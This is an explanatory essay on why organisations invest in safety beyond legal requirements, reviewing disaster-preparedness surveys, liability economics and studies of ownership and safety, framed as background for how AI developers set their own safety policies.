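# Which organisations invest in safety without being required to, and what this implies for AI developers

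## What counts as voluntary safety investment, and why would a firm make it?

Voluntary safety investment is the money or staff time an organisation spends, or the revenue it forgoes, to reduce a hazard beyond what the law requires. A warehouse owner in an earthquake zone invests voluntarily by bolting the shelving to the walls when no building code requires it. So does a chemical company that cuts its emissions below the limit in its permit, or an AI company that holds back a finished model for further tests when it could lawfully sell it. Some organisations spend a good deal on such measures, while others in the same trade, with the same hazard, spend almost nothing. Economists and disaster researchers have studied what distinguishes them, mostly outside the technology industry. The answer matters for AI developers because much of what they do about severe risks is based on policies they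 wrote themselves.

Here, "what the law requires" covers only duties that an authority can enforce before anything goes wrong, such as those set by statutes, regulations and permits. It excludes the duty of reasonable care under negligence law, where a court decides after an accident whether the firm took reasonable care and makes it pay damages if it did not. If that duty counted as a requirement, hardly any sensible precaution would be voluntary. The prospect of paying damages counts instead as one of the firm's reasons for spending on safety.

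### Mitigation, preparedness and some borderline cases

The National Research Council's *Facing Hazards and Disasters* (2006), a review of American disaster research, distinguishes hazard mitigation from emergency preparedness. Mitigation consists of measures put in place before a disaster that give protection without anyone having to act when it happens, such as strengthening a building or raising a house above the floodplain. Preparedness consists of the plans, training and equipment that let people act during the emergency, such as an evacuation plan, which works only if the staff know it.

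Safety investment is voluntary if no law requires it, whatever the firm's motive. This matters most for measures that firms take to head off a law. After the lethal toxic release at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, a survey by the American chemical industry's trade association showed that the public trusted chemical firms about as little as tobacco firms. The association then set up Responsible Care, a programme of health, safety and environmental codes that every member had to accept. The economist Thomas Lyon, who recounts the episode in the policy magazine Regulation (2003), says that one of the programme's main aims was to forestall government intervention. Spending under the programme was still voluntary because no law required it, though it would have become compliance if a law had.

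Firms sometimes want regulation, and the safety efforts they make before it arrives still count as voluntary. In 1988 DuPont volunteered to stop making chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, by 1999. By 1990 governments had tightened the international agreement on these chemicals into a complete phase-out, and DuPont gained the most because it was ahead in developing substitutes.

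An insurer's demand is a contract term, and a firm can refuse it by paying a higher premium or going without cover. Sprinklers that a firm installs to please its insurer therefore count as voluntary, unless the law requires the firm to be insured, in which case the insurer is in effect enforcing a legal duty. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, a theoretical paper on parties that cannot pay for all the harm they cause, Shavell (1986) pointed out that insurers can tie premiums to a device if they can easily verify that it is there, but find this much harder with behaviour. In his example, an insurer cannot tell how well a nuclear utility trains its operators, so the utility has less reason to train them once it is insured. On this reasoning, insurance should favour mitigation over preparedness.

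A measure that also raises output or saves money is harder to classify. Dow Chemical, working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, cut toxic emissions at its plant in Midland, Michigan, by 37% and saved $5.6 million a year, according to Lyon's article in Regulation. A workable test is whether the firm would have bought the measure if it did nothing for safety. If so, the measure is an ordinary investment that happens to improve safety, and a firm that claims credit for it is claiming what Lyon, writing about greenhouse gases, calls an "anyway" reduction. The Midland project counts as safety investment because it began as a search for ways to cut emissions, and the savings lower its net cost. The prospect of savings doesn't always persuade firms to take on such projects. The environmental group later contacted 65 other firms, and none took up the offer. They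 may have doubted the savings or disliked the idea of an outsider going through their plant.

### Membership, disclosure and accident records

Outsiders seldom see what a firm spends on safety, so researchers often use something they can observe instead, such as membership of a voluntary scheme. But joining may require little more than a signature, and the firms that join may be the ones that were already safer. Joining or announcing a scheme without changing what anyone does is called symbolic adoption.

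Disclosure has a similar weakness, since a published policy shows only what a firm has written down. Disaster researchers speak of a "paper plan syndrome" and, following Lee Clarke, of "fantasy documents", plans that an organisation never carries out or trains its staff to follow. *Exploring the Relationship between Hazard Adjustments and Risk Managers in Organizations* (Sadiq and Graham, 2016) cites a survey of American businesses in which most had a disaster recovery plan, yet two-thirds of them relied on manual processes that might not meet the firms' own recovery targets. Disclosure can also understate investment, because a firm may spend heavily on safety and publish nothing about it.

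Accident rates may be the most direct measure for common injuries, but they carry very little information about rare accidents. Suppose one plant has a 2% chance of a major accident each year, and another, which has spent heavily on safety, has a 1% chance. The first has an 82% chance of going ten years without a major accident and the second has a 90% chance, so their records would probably not show which is safer.

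Small accidents are more common than large ones, but they can become rarer while the danger of large ones grows. The National Research Council describes how this happens behind levees. People assume the levee protects them completely and build more on the land behind it, and eventually a flood overtops it. In the long run, the levee prevents the small, frequent losses but makes the rare catastrophic one larger, so the loss record looks excellent most of the time.

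### The decision rule

The standard way to judge how much precaution is enough comes from a court case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor in 1944 and sank while its attendant was ashore. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is liable if B is less than P times L. Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, note that writers on law and economics treat this as the first use of cost-benefit analysis to decide negligence, but argue that Hand's own test differed somewhat from the modern one.

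Hand was asking what an owner ought to do. To predict what a firm will do, one has to count only the gains and costs that reach the firm. It invests if

s × Δp × L + B > c

where L is the total loss from an accident, whoever suffers it; Δp is the amount by which the measure reduces the accident's probability; s is the share of the loss that the firm itself bears; B is any other gain to the firm, such as a better reputation, lighter inspection or an averted law; and c is the cost of the measure. (Hand's letter B stood for the cost, which is c in this rule.) The probability is the reduction and not the whole risk because few precautions remove a hazard altogether.

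A safety measure might cost $2 million and, over its working life, lower the chance of a $500 million accident by one percentage point. It would save society an expected $5 million (1% of $500 million), which is more than it costs. But a firm that bears 30% of the loss would save only $1.5 million in expectation, so it would not invest. If the measure also brought the firm $0.8 million through lighter inspection and goodwill, the firm's expected gain would rise to $2.3 million and it would invest. Without that extra gain, the measure would pay for the firm only if it bore more than 40% of the loss.

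A court applying Hand's test might well find the firm negligent for leaving the measure out, since $2 million is less than $5 million. One reason the firm would still bear only 30% of the loss is that it may be unable to pay in full. In Shavell's illustration, someone with assets of $30,000 treats an accident that creates a liability of $100,000 exactly like one that creates a liability of $30,000, because he loses everything he has either way. Victims may also never sue. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) lists both problems among the considerations in choosing between liability and regulation. Together, they mean that a firm that could pay half of a $500 million loss, and expects victims to sue successfully six times in ten, would expect to bear 30% of it.

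Some losses never lead to a claim. The National Research Council reports a comparison of three ways to protect a city's water system against earthquakes. The largest benefit by far was less disruption to customers' businesses. A moderately priced upgrade was the best choice if that benefit was counted, but doing nothing was best if it was left out.

A firm's incentive to invest also depends on the form of liability. Under strict liability a firm pays for every accident it causes, so a precaution only makes payment less likely. Under negligence, as Shavell shows, a firm that takes adequate care isn't liable at all, which gives it a stronger incentive. Suppose that the measure in the example cuts the probability of an accident from 2% to 1% and amounts to adequate care, and that the firm's 30% share consists wholly of damages. The firm then expects to pay $3 million (2% of $150 million) without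 the measure and nothing with it. This saving exceeds the measure's $2 million cost, so the firm invests even without any incentive from reputation or regulators. The saving is $1.5 million more than under strict liability, and in the decision rule this additional amount is part of B. The example assumes that firms and courts know what adequate care is, which is least likely where the technology is new.

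The value of an averted law is the hardest part of B to estimate, but there is evidence that it is not zero. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) used growth in the membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation, and found that a greater threat led firms to reduce their toxic releases. In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, fairly modest voluntary programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking stricter rules, which suggests how firms could benefit from acting voluntarily. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part, so this benefit depends partly on what a firm's competitors do.

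Each feature that researchers have studied should work through one or more of these terms.

| Feature | Terms it should change | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Size | s, c | A firm with more assets can pay, and so stands to lose, more of a large loss. It can also spread the cost of a safety specialist over more activity. |
| Ownership | s, B | Owners who expect to sell soon may escape a later loss. A parent company with a brand to protect gains more from a good reputation. |
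| Past accidents | Δp and L as the firm estimates them; B | An accident can change managers' view of the hazard, and it draws attention from customers and officials. |
| Regulatory exposure | B, s | Lighter inspection and averted rules are worth more to a firm that regulators watch closely. Fines raise the firm's share of the loss. |

Some of these predictions could fail. In Shavell's model, parties with very few assets take no care under strict liability, and above a certain point care rises with assets, which is why we might expect more care from large firms. But a large firm may also cause a larger accident, and if L grows as fast as the firm does, s doesn't change. The rule also treats a 1% chance of losing $150 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $1.5 million, but managers may give the risk more weight than that or ignore it.

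### What surveys and regressions can show

Most studies of disaster preparedness ask organisations which safety measures on a list they have adopted, and score them by the number. Sadiq and Graham counted ten measures in this way, using a survey from Memphis, Tennessee. Mentioning a possible disaster in a meeting earned one point, the same as strengthening part of a building. Three of the ten items were talk of this kind, so an organisation could score three without having done anything, although Sadiq and Graham also analysed talk and action separately. Such a score only loosely measures investment, because it doesn't account for what each measure cost or how far it reduced the risk.

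Researchers then look for predictors, which are features associated with higher scores, but a simple comparison can mislead. For example, hospitals might adopt seven measures on average and shops three, regardless of size. If hospitals make up 80% of large organisations and 20% of small ones, and the rest are shops, large organisations will average 6.2 measures and small ones 3.8, even though size has no effect. The type of organisation is a confounder because it is related to both size and score, and here it accounts for the whole gap.

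The usual remedy is regression, a statistical method that estimates how much the score differs between organisations that differ in one feature but are alike in the others the researcher has measured. Researchers call this "holding all other variables constant". In the imaginary case, a regression that included the type of organisation would compare hospitals with hospitals and shops with shops, and would estimate the effect of size as zero. Researchers call an estimate statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so large, but a significant estimate can still be too small to matter.

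Regression can adjust only for what someone has measured. Sadiq and Graham had no data on organisational culture, earlier experience of disasters, the organisation's age or the regulation of its industry, and any of these might explain an association they found. Cause and effect may also be reversed. They asked whether organisations with a risk manager adopt more measures, but point out that a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether the manager or the measures came first. Studies that follow the same firms before and after a change, and compare them with similar firms the change did not affect, give better evidence of cause, but they are rarer because they need years of records.

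Employers' survey answers may also be unreliable. Sadiq, Tharp and Graham (2016), in *FEMA versus Local Governments*, point out that surveys of employers have small samples, uneven response rates and no standard person to ask. In Memphis the researchers wrote to 733 organisations and 227 replied. The respondents included 51 risk managers, 44 owners and 4 religious leaders, who probably knew different things about their organisations. The 69% who did not reply may well have been less interested in disasters, in which case the survey makes organisations in general look better prepared than they are.

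Leaders also have reasons to exaggerate how prepared their firms are. Admitting to poor preparation is embarrassing and might alarm customers or help a plaintiff. Some leaders exaggerate sincerely, because they assume that having a plan means being able to carry it out. Security Sales & Integration's *Crisis24 Survey* (2026) describes a poll of 303 senior American business leaders. According to the announcement, the poll found a wide gap between how prepared they believed their firms to be and how those firms had actually fared. Crisis24 sells risk-management services and paid for the poll, so it had an interest in finding such a gap.

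For this reason, *Exploring the Predictors of Organizational Preparedness for Natural Disasters* (Sadiq and Graham, 2016) uses a national online survey of 2,008 employees, with a response rate of 48%. Employees have less to gain from flattering the firm, but they may not know about a backup data centre or a reinforced roof, so the survey could understate mitigation in particular.

The effect of exaggeration on a survey depends on which organisations exaggerate. If every organisation claims one measure too many, the average will be too high, but the difference between large and small organisations will still be correct. Large organisations have public-relations staff and lawyers, and if this leads them to exaggerate more than small ones, size will appear to predict safety even where it does not. Adjusting for sector or ownership will not remove this error.

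## Do larger organisations do more to reduce hazards?

Disaster researchers have linked safety measures to size more consistently than to any other feature of an organisation. The finding goes back to 1979, when Quarantelli and colleagues studied how chemical companies and public agencies planned for chemical emergencies. Sadiq (2010), in *Digging through Disaster Rubble in Search of the Determinants of Organizational Mitigation*, reports that the larger companies in their study planned more than the smaller ones. He says in one place that the study covered 18 communities and in another that it covered 18 companies, so the number of firms studied is unclear. In the early 1990s Drabek found that tourist firms with more employees had more extensive evacuation plans, as did firms that belonged to a chain.

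The Disaster Research Center at the University of Delaware ran larger surveys. Dahlhamer and D'Souza (1995), in *Determinants Of Business Disaster Preparedness In Two U.S. Metropolitan Areas*, analysed answers from 737 businesses in and around Memphis, Tennessee, and 1,079 in and around Des Moines, Iowa. In both areas, preparedness was related to the size of the business, whether it owned or leased its premises, and whether it had been through a disaster before. Webb, Tierney and Dahlhamer (2000), in *Businesses and Disasters*, summarised five of the centre's mail surveys, covering about 5,000 private firms from Florida to California. According to Sadiq, they judged size to be the most important predictor of preparedness.

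These papers overlap, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent studies would. The later summary covers five areas, including Memphis and Des Moines, and Sadiq's papers repeatedly use one Memphis survey from 2006. Still, more than one research team has found the association, and it appears in chemical plants, hotels and ordinary businesses.

### The Memphis survey

Memphis is a useful place to study voluntary measures because its worst hazard is severe and rare. The nearby New Madrid fault zone produced three earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more in the winter of 1811–12 and nothing comparable in recent times. Managers there must decide whether to spend money preparing for the kind of earthquake that nobody they know has lived through.

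The researchers sorted local organisations into seven bands by number of employees, from 1–9 up to 500 or more. They wrote to 100 organisations in each of the six lower bands, all 101 in the top band and 32 utility companies, making up the 733 mentioned earlier. A purely random sample would have consisted mostly of very small firms. Replies came from 227 organisations. Of those whose size Sadiq could establish, 47 had between 100 and 249 employees and only 14 had 500 or more, so the survey provides little evidence about very large organisations.

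Respondents reported an average of 4.3 of the survey's ten activities for the past year. Some organisations reported none of the ten and some reported all of them, which causes trouble for ordinary regression, because a straight line fitted to such scores can run below zero or above ten. Sadiq therefore used a Tobit regression. This method assumes that behind each observed score Y there is a latent score Y*, roughly the organisation's inclination to take measures, which can have any value:

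Y* = a + b₁ × (size band) + b₂ × (single location) + other features + chance

Y = 0 if Y* is below 0; Y = 10 if Y* is above 10; otherwise Y = Y*

Firms with latent scores of −3 and −0.5 would both report no activities, although the firm at −0.5 is much closer to undertaking one. Sadiq's equation also included the organisation's sector, its concern about disasters and the obstacles it saw to planning for them.

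The regression predicts a latent score 0.84 higher for each step up in size band. An organisation with 250–499 employees is four bands above one with 10–19, so its predicted score is about 3.4 higher. The predicted score for an organisation with a single location is 2.71 lower than for a branch, subsidiary or headquarters with the same number of employees. This difference is equivalent to more than three size bands.

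Sadiq reads these coefficients as changes in the number of activities, which overstates the effects. A firm whose latent score is far below zero still carries out none of the activities when that score rises a little. The change in the expected number of activities is the coefficient multiplied by the probability that the latent score lies between 0 and 10. If that probability were 75% throughout, moving up four bands would add about 2.5 activities instead of 3.4, which is still a large difference when the average is 4.3.

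The result also held under some changes to the analysis. Sadiq had treated missing answers as zeros, which raised the number of usable cases from 146 to 215. When he dropped the incomplete cases instead, four of his other predictors were no longer statistically significant, but size and single location still were. When he analysed the ten activities one at a time, size was a significant predictor of all ten, and single location of nine.

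### Talking and acting

The score counts talk as well as practical steps, and large organisations did more of both. In *Adoption of Hazard Adjustments by Large and Small Organizations*, Sadiq (2011) used the same survey to examine the two separately, counting organisations with up to 19 employees as small and the rest as large. Large organisations had taken an average of 3.36 of the seven practical steps, against 1.39 for small ones. For the three kinds of talk, the averages were 2.03 and 1.00. The gap was proportionally a little wider for action than for talk. Moving the dividing line to 99 employees left both gaps almost unchanged.

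| Activity in the past year | Small organisations | Large organisations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held disaster training or workshops in-house | 11.9% | 55.1% | 4.6 |
| Arranged visits by consultants or experts | 8.5% | 33.3% | 3.9 |
| Discussed long-term recovery in a meeting | 16.9% | 50.6% | 3.0 |
| Attended meetings or courses elsewhere | 18.6% | 55.1% | 3.0 |
| Took structural measures, such as strengthening a building | 10.2% | 27.6% | 2.7 |
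| Discussed short-term responses in a meeting | 35.6% | 72.4% | 2.0 |
| Took non-structural measures, such as securing computers | 33.9% | 61.5% | 1.8 |
| Gave customers or the public information | 18.6% | 33.3% | 1.8 |
| Assessed vulnerability or likely losses | 33.9% | 59.6% | 1.8 |
| Mentioned a possible disaster in a meeting | 44.1% | 74.4% | 1.7 |

Mentioning a disaster in a meeting was the most common activity in both groups, and is among the cheapest. Fewer than three in ten large organisations had strengthened any part of a building, so having more money does not guarantee that an organisation will take expensive precautions.

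The wording of the question may exaggerate the gap. The researchers asked whether an organisation had done each thing at all, and an organisation with more buildings has more chances to answer yes. Suppose each building in Memphis independently had a 10% chance of being strengthened in a given year. Then 10% of organisations with one building would answer yes, as would 27% of organisations with three (1 − 0.9³). That is almost exactly the difference between small and large organisations in the table, and it would arise even if large organisations took no more care of each building. Sadiq's papers don't give the number of buildings, so this explanation is only a possibility. The one-year limit may also exaggerate the gap, since a shop that bolted down its shelves three years ago would answer no, while a hospital with many departments will probably have secured something recently.

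Some of the activities, such as holding workshops, also suit large organisations better. The owner of a café with five employees can tell them during a shift what to do in an earthquake, and would probably not count that as a workshop.

### Asking employees

Exaggeration by managers is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Sadiq and Graham surveyed 2,008 employees instead and found that size was again a consistent predictor of preparedness. They measured size as the number of people at the respondent's own workplace, which may be one branch of a much bigger company.

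*Determinants of Organizational Preparedness for Floods* (Sadiq, 2017) appears to use the same survey, so the two papers count as one confirmation. It examines whether employers had provided disaster training such as first aid, talked with employees about preparedness, and given them written information on where to meet after a disaster. Workplaces with 500 or more people were 33 to 35 percentage points more likely to have taken each measure than workplaces with fewer than 100, with other features, including the organisation's age, ownership of the building and past flooding, held at their averages. The earlier Memphis regression left out those three features, so it could not rule out that one of them explained the apparent effect of size.

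The organisation's age was the only other feature that predicted all three measures. Organisations more than forty years old were 35 to 47 percentage points ahead of those less than a year old. In earlier research, Drabek found that older tourist firms prepared more, but a study of businesses in Santa Cruz, California, found that older ones prepared less. Part of Sadiq's result may come from his question, which set no time limit, so older organisations had had more years in which to do things like run a first-aid course.

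This survey also has weaknesses. The 48% response rate counts only people who had joined the survey company's panel. The rate falls to 4.3% when those who declined to join are included, although the company weighted the answers to resemble the American population. About one employee in six gave no usable answer on each measure. Sadiq acknowledges that none of the measures is specific to floods, despite the paper's title. None of them makes a building stronger either, so his results support the link between size and preparedness, while the evidence on physical mitigation still comes mainly from what managers in Memphis said about their own organisations.

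### Why size might matter

The usual explanation is that large organisations have more resources. Sadiq himself says researchers should test this claim more thoroughly. The claim also combines at least two different ideas, fixed costs and spare staff.

A fixed cost is one that doesn't grow with the organisation. For example, a consultant might charge nearly the same to inspect a small office as a large one. Suppose a safety measure costs $3,000 plus $40 per employee, and saves the firm an expected $100 per employee. A firm with 20 employees would pay $3,800 to save $2,000, so it declines. A firm with 200 would pay $11,000 to save $20,000, so it goes ahead. The expected saving exceeds the cost for any firm with more than 50 employees ($3,000 ÷ $60 net saving per employee). If there are many such measures with different thresholds, larger firms will adopt more of them even if their managers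 care no more about safety than those at smaller firms.

If fixed costs explain the gap, it should be widest for measures with large fixed costs. The table partly supports this. Large organisations were about four times as likely to bring in experts, but less than twice as likely to secure computers, where the cost rises with the number of computers. Assessing vulnerability fits less well, because it should also have a large fixed cost, but large organisations were only 1.8 times as likely to do it.

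Large organisations also have more spare staff, which may explain some of the difference that fixed costs do not. Discussing long-term recovery costs almost no money, but large organisations were three times as likely to have done it. The owner of a small firm who also does the accounts and serves customers may never find the time. Sending someone on a course is also harder for a firm with five employees, because it loses a fifth of its workforce for the day.

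Large organisations may also have more at stake, since they can pay more of a big loss before going bankrupt. A lower chance of being hit seems less likely to explain small firms' inaction. *Small Businesses and Natural Disasters* (2024), from the US Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, reports that droughts, hurricanes and fires disproportionately affect small businesses, defined as those with fewer than 500 employees. Small firms may still expect to lose little. Glenn (2024), describing a survey for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation, reports that 94% of leaders of small and medium-sized businesses believed their business would recover from a disaster, while only 26% had a disaster plan. He gives no figures for large firms, whose leaders may be just as optimistic.

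Small firms do take costly measures when the danger is obvious. *Assessing preparedness of small businesses for hurricane disasters* (2017) is based on telephone interviews with business owners in southern Mississippi, whose two most common precautions were structural mitigation and risk transfer, mainly insurance. Location in a coastal county exposed to storm surge strongly predicted some kinds of preparation. Size mattered even among these small firms, but zoning rules and compulsory insurance did too, so some of the precautions were probably not voluntary.

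The other surveys have the same problem, because the researchers did not ask which measures the law required. Sadiq suggests that schools and health organisations scored higher in Memphis because governments regulate them heavily. If some safety rules apply only to employers above a certain size, compliance with those rules will look like an effect of size.

### Branches and head offices

The usual explanation for the difference between single-site organisations and the rest is orders from head office. Quarantelli and colleagues found in 1979 that national chemical companies prepared more than local ones. Dahlhamer and D'Souza later suggested that corporate headquarters require their branches to prepare. A branch manager may therefore run a fire drill that the owner of an independent shop would not.

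The employee survey is roughly consistent with this. Holding the number of people at the workplace constant, Sadiq found that single-site organisations were 9 percentage points less likely to provide training and 11 points less likely to give out written information. The difference for talking with employees was only 4 points and not statistically significant. A head office can check whether a branch has held a course or put up a notice more easily than it can check what the manager said to the staff. However, the three estimates are close enough that the differences between them could be due to chance.

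Head offices also save their branches money. A chain can write one emergency plan and send it to 500 branches, whereas an independent shop has to pay for its own. The single-site result would appear even if head offices only offered help. It may also be partly a size effect, since a bank branch with 15 employees counts as a small workplace even if the bank employs 50,000 people. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to ask branches which measures head office had ordered and which it had paid for. The Memphis data are particularly poor for this purpose because headquarters and branches are in the same category.

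### Total and proportional spending

All of this evidence concerns how many kinds of measure an organisation takes. It doesn't show how much the organisation spends in relation to the danger, and on that basis small organisations might do better. Suppose that safety spending S depends on the number of employees n in this way:

S = k × nᵇ

where k is a constant. Total spending rises with size whenever b is greater than 0, but spending per employee rises only if b is greater than 1. If b is 0.7, a firm with ten times as many employees spends five times as much in total (10^0.7 ≈ 5.0) and half as much per employee. Ten firms with 100 employees each would together spend twice as much as one firm with 1,000.

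The Memphis scores are compatible with b being above or below 1. An organisation in the 250–499 band has about 25 times as many employees as one in the 10–19 band, and the regression predicts that it will take perhaps two or three more kinds of measure. It might spend more than 25 times as much if it trains every employee, or hardly more than the small organisation if it sends one manager on a course. The researchers asked organisations about the resources they devoted to disaster planning, but Sadiq's two papers on the Memphis survey analyse only the yes-or-no answers.

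A firm can spend less per employee than another and still be as safe. In the earlier example, where the measure costs $3,000 plus $40 per employee, a firm with 20 employees doesn't adopt it and spends nothing. A firm with 60 spends $90 per employee, one with 200 spends $55 and one with 2,000 spends $41.50, but all three give each employee the same protection.

The number of employees is also a poor measure of danger when an accident would mainly hurt people outside the organisation. A chemical plant with 50 workers can endanger a whole town, and a frontier AI developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, may create risks that are very large relative to its staff. If danger grows faster than the workforce, a large organisation's spending looks worse per unit of danger than it does per employee. For example, if b is 0.7 and danger grows as n^1.2, a firm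 with ten times as many employees would spend only about a third as much per unit of danger (10^−0.5 ≈ 0.32).

Ordinary workplace injuries would allow a better test than earthquakes because they are common enough to count. Researchers could compare safety spending and injuries per worker at small and large firms in the same trade. Large firms should have higher injury rates if they are neglecting safety, but not if they spend less per worker only because safety is cheaper at scale.

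## How do ownership and financial pressure affect safety?

Organisations of the same size that face the same hazard may still differ in who owns them and how much money they can spare. Ownership affects whose losses managers consider. A town council answers to people who live near its buildings, whereas a large company's shareholders may live anywhere and can sell their shares quickly. Debt and weak profits limit what managers can spend, even when the owners want a safer plant.

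### Government, nonprofit and private employers

Government bodies tend to score higher than private firms in surveys of disaster preparedness. Chikoto, Sadiq and Fordyce (2013) found that public organisations in the Memphis survey had adopted more measures than private ones. Fowler, Kling and Larson (2007) asked former students of a university in the south-western United States how well prepared their employers were. Government employees gave the highest ratings and employees of private firms the lowest, with nonprofit employees in between.

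Sadiq and Tyler (2016), in *Variations in public and private employees' perceptions of organizational preparedness*, looked for the same difference nationally. They used the survey of 2,008 employees but left out the 374 who worked for nonprofits. They expected private firms to be better prepared, on the theory that their staff identify more closely with their employer, which improves performance. The employees' answers instead suggested that public organisations were better prepared.

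| Measure at the respondent's workplace | Government | Private | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster training, such as first aid | 82% | 61% | 14 points |
| Written information on where to meet | 73% | 55% | 11 points |
| First-aid kit or extra medical supplies | 93% | 89% | Not statistically significant |

Adjusting for size, age, sector, past disasters and several other features removes about a third of the gap in training. Some of the rest may come from the nature of government work. The question counted first-aid courses as disaster training, and police and fire services teach first aid because their staff need it for the job. The sector adjustment covers only education, health, finance and trade, so it cannot remove this effect. Some public employers may also have had a legal duty to provide the training.

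There are also reasons to expect government bodies to be cautious. They rarely go bankrupt, so they can't escape a large loss by closing down. They have no profits to protect, and they answer to politicians, who dislike public failures. None of the surveys tested these explanations against each other.

Tyler, Sadiq and Chikoto-Schultz (2019), in *Variations in Employees' Perceptions of Organizational Disaster Preparedness*, also included nonprofit employees, for a total of 1,960 employees. They again found that the three sectors adopted different kinds of preparedness measures and had different motivations. They appear to have used the same national survey, so their result does not independently confirm the earlier one. Like the surveys on size, these studies all count preparedness measures rather than spending.

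### Listed companies and other private firms

Private-sector firms also differ in who owns them. Anyone can buy shares in a listed company, while an unlisted one may belong to a few people, a family or a group of customers. Theorists disagree about which type should do less harm. *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms* (Shive and Forster, 2019) describes a model by Hart and Zingales in which listed companies undergo an "amoral drift" because each of their many shareholders feels hardly any responsibility for what the company does, whereas the owners of a closely held firm feel a good deal.

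The theory in *Firm Ownership and Pollution* leads to the opposite prediction. Suppose that a measure costs a firm c and brings benefits worth V, spread evenly over a population of N people. A shareholder who owns a fraction a of the firm pays a × c through lower profits and receives V/N as a member of the public, so she favours the measure if

V/N > a × c

In a town of 10,000 people, a pollution filter that costs the local firm $1 million and brings $2 million of benefits is worth $200 to each resident. A resident who owns half the firm would pay $500,000 of the cost and vote against the filter, while one who owns a ten-thousandth would pay $100 and vote for it. If each resident owned an equal share of the firm, they would all favour the filter whenever its total benefits exceeded its cost, which is the test that someone concerned with the whole town would apply. On this theory, firms with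 many small shareholders should pollute less, but only if those shareholders live with the pollution and have a say in what the firm does about it.

Shive and Forster compared the two kinds of firm by their greenhouse gas emissions, which suit the comparison because the polluter suffers hardly any of the harm. This makes s close to zero in the decision rule, so a firm has little reason to cut emissions unless it gains in some other way or its owners care. They matched the US Environmental Protection Agency's records for 2007 to 2016 with company accounts. After adjusting for size, debt, industry, state and other features, they found that independent private firms (those without a private-equity owner) emitted 33% less than listed ones. Among the largest emitters, the difference was 72%.

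Before these adjustments, independent private firms emitted more per dollar of revenue than listed firms, partly because more of them are in heavily polluting industries. After the adjustments, they emitted less, and this held when the researchers paired each private firm with the listed firm closest to it in size in the same industry.

Newer equipment explains part of the difference. For electric utilities, Shive and Forster could compare emissions per unit of electricity, and independent private utilities emitted about 17% less (calculated from their coefficient of −0.188). Adjusting for the age of the generators halved this gap, and for firms as a whole it was no longer statistically significant. Private owners may have bought newer generators to pollute less, or they may have built their plants later.

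It is also unclear which feature of private ownership matters. The most common type of private energy firm is the cooperative, which belongs to its customers. A cooperative has many small owners who live near its power stations, so its low emissions would fit both the theory that small owners want less pollution and the theory that close owners feel responsible. The gap was even wider for nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide, which do more of their damage near the plant. The sulphur dioxide gap was 99%, so large that it probably reflects the choice of fuel, since gas-fired plants emit almost none.

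Listed firms emitted less pollution if mutual funds owned more of their shares. An increase of ten percentage points in the funds' holding was associated with a fall of about 10% in emissions. Fund managers may press companies to pollute less, or they may prefer to buy shares in companies that already pollute less.

Coal mines provide a closer comparison, because the same mine can pass from one kind of owner to another. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) uses records from 4,257 American mines and their 1,411 owners. Of those owners, 68 were publicly listed at some point. The paper examines how safety changed when a listed company bought a mine or the mine's owner went public. The coal seam and mining method stay the same through such a change, so they can't explain a difference in safety.

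Gilje and Wittry found that a coal mine's safety violations rose after it came under listed ownership. The increase was mainly in violations that federal inspectors considered unlikely to cause an accident, which rose by nearly 57%. The researchers found no sign that listed owners took the most obvious risks. Deaths also rose, by about four times the sample average, but deaths at any one mine are so rare that this estimate must depend on few accidents. After the change in ownership, mines produced 13.2% more coal per hour of mining. Violations rose most at the mines whose productivity had grown most, which suggests that the new owners were trading safety for output. Gilje and Wittry estimate that the extra output added roughly $3.19 million a year to an average mine's profit.

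These violations are breaches of the law, so strictly they measure compliance rather than voluntary investment. But when the inspectors' office moved further away, violations rose at listed mines and not at private ones, so private owners seem to have had their own reasons to keep their mines safe. The effect of listing also appeared only at mines near the company's headquarters. Private owners there probably knew the miners, or at least lived in the same community, unlike the shareholders who replaced them.

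Listed companies face more public scrutiny, which could make them safer. Christensen and colleagues (2017), as summarised by Gilje and Wittry, found that when a law made listed mining companies include their safety records in their financial reports, their mines became safer and their workers produced less. Over the longer record, however, listed mines were still less safe than private ones. Shive and Forster found no sign that disclosure reduced emissions. Private firms that had to file annual financial reports emitted more than those that did not, perhaps because the firms that file are mostly the biggest energy producers.

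### Private-equity buyouts

Private-equity firms buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit some years later. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that injuries fell after such buyouts, although critics expect these owners to cut maintenance and training to raise cash. The study covered 395 workplaces belonging to 114 listed companies bought between 1997 and 2007. It compared each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry, from four years before the buyout to four years after.

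Before the buyouts, the acquired workplaces had 6.7 injuries a year for every 100 employees. Afterwards, the rate fell by 0.74 to 1.00 more than at the comparison workplaces, a reduction of 11% to 15%. This meant three or four fewer injuries a year at a workplace of average size. The fall began in the second year, which is consistent with new working methods taking time to introduce.

Reported injuries might also have fallen because new owners discouraged staff from reporting them, but unannounced federal inspections make this less likely to be the whole explanation. After a buyout, inspectors were about 9% to 12% less likely to find a violation, and 22% to 29% less likely to find a serious one. Employment fell by 13%, but mostly at workplaces that were already relatively safe, so the companies did not simply get rid of dangerous jobs.

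Private-equity firms choose which companies to buy, so they may pick ones whose safety is about to improve anyway. The two groups of workplaces followed similar trends before the buyouts, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Injuries did not fall detectably when private-equity firms bought companies that were already private, but there were only 108 such workplaces. The improvement may therefore have come from leaving the stock market rather than from private-equity ownership itself, which would be consistent with the results from coal mines.

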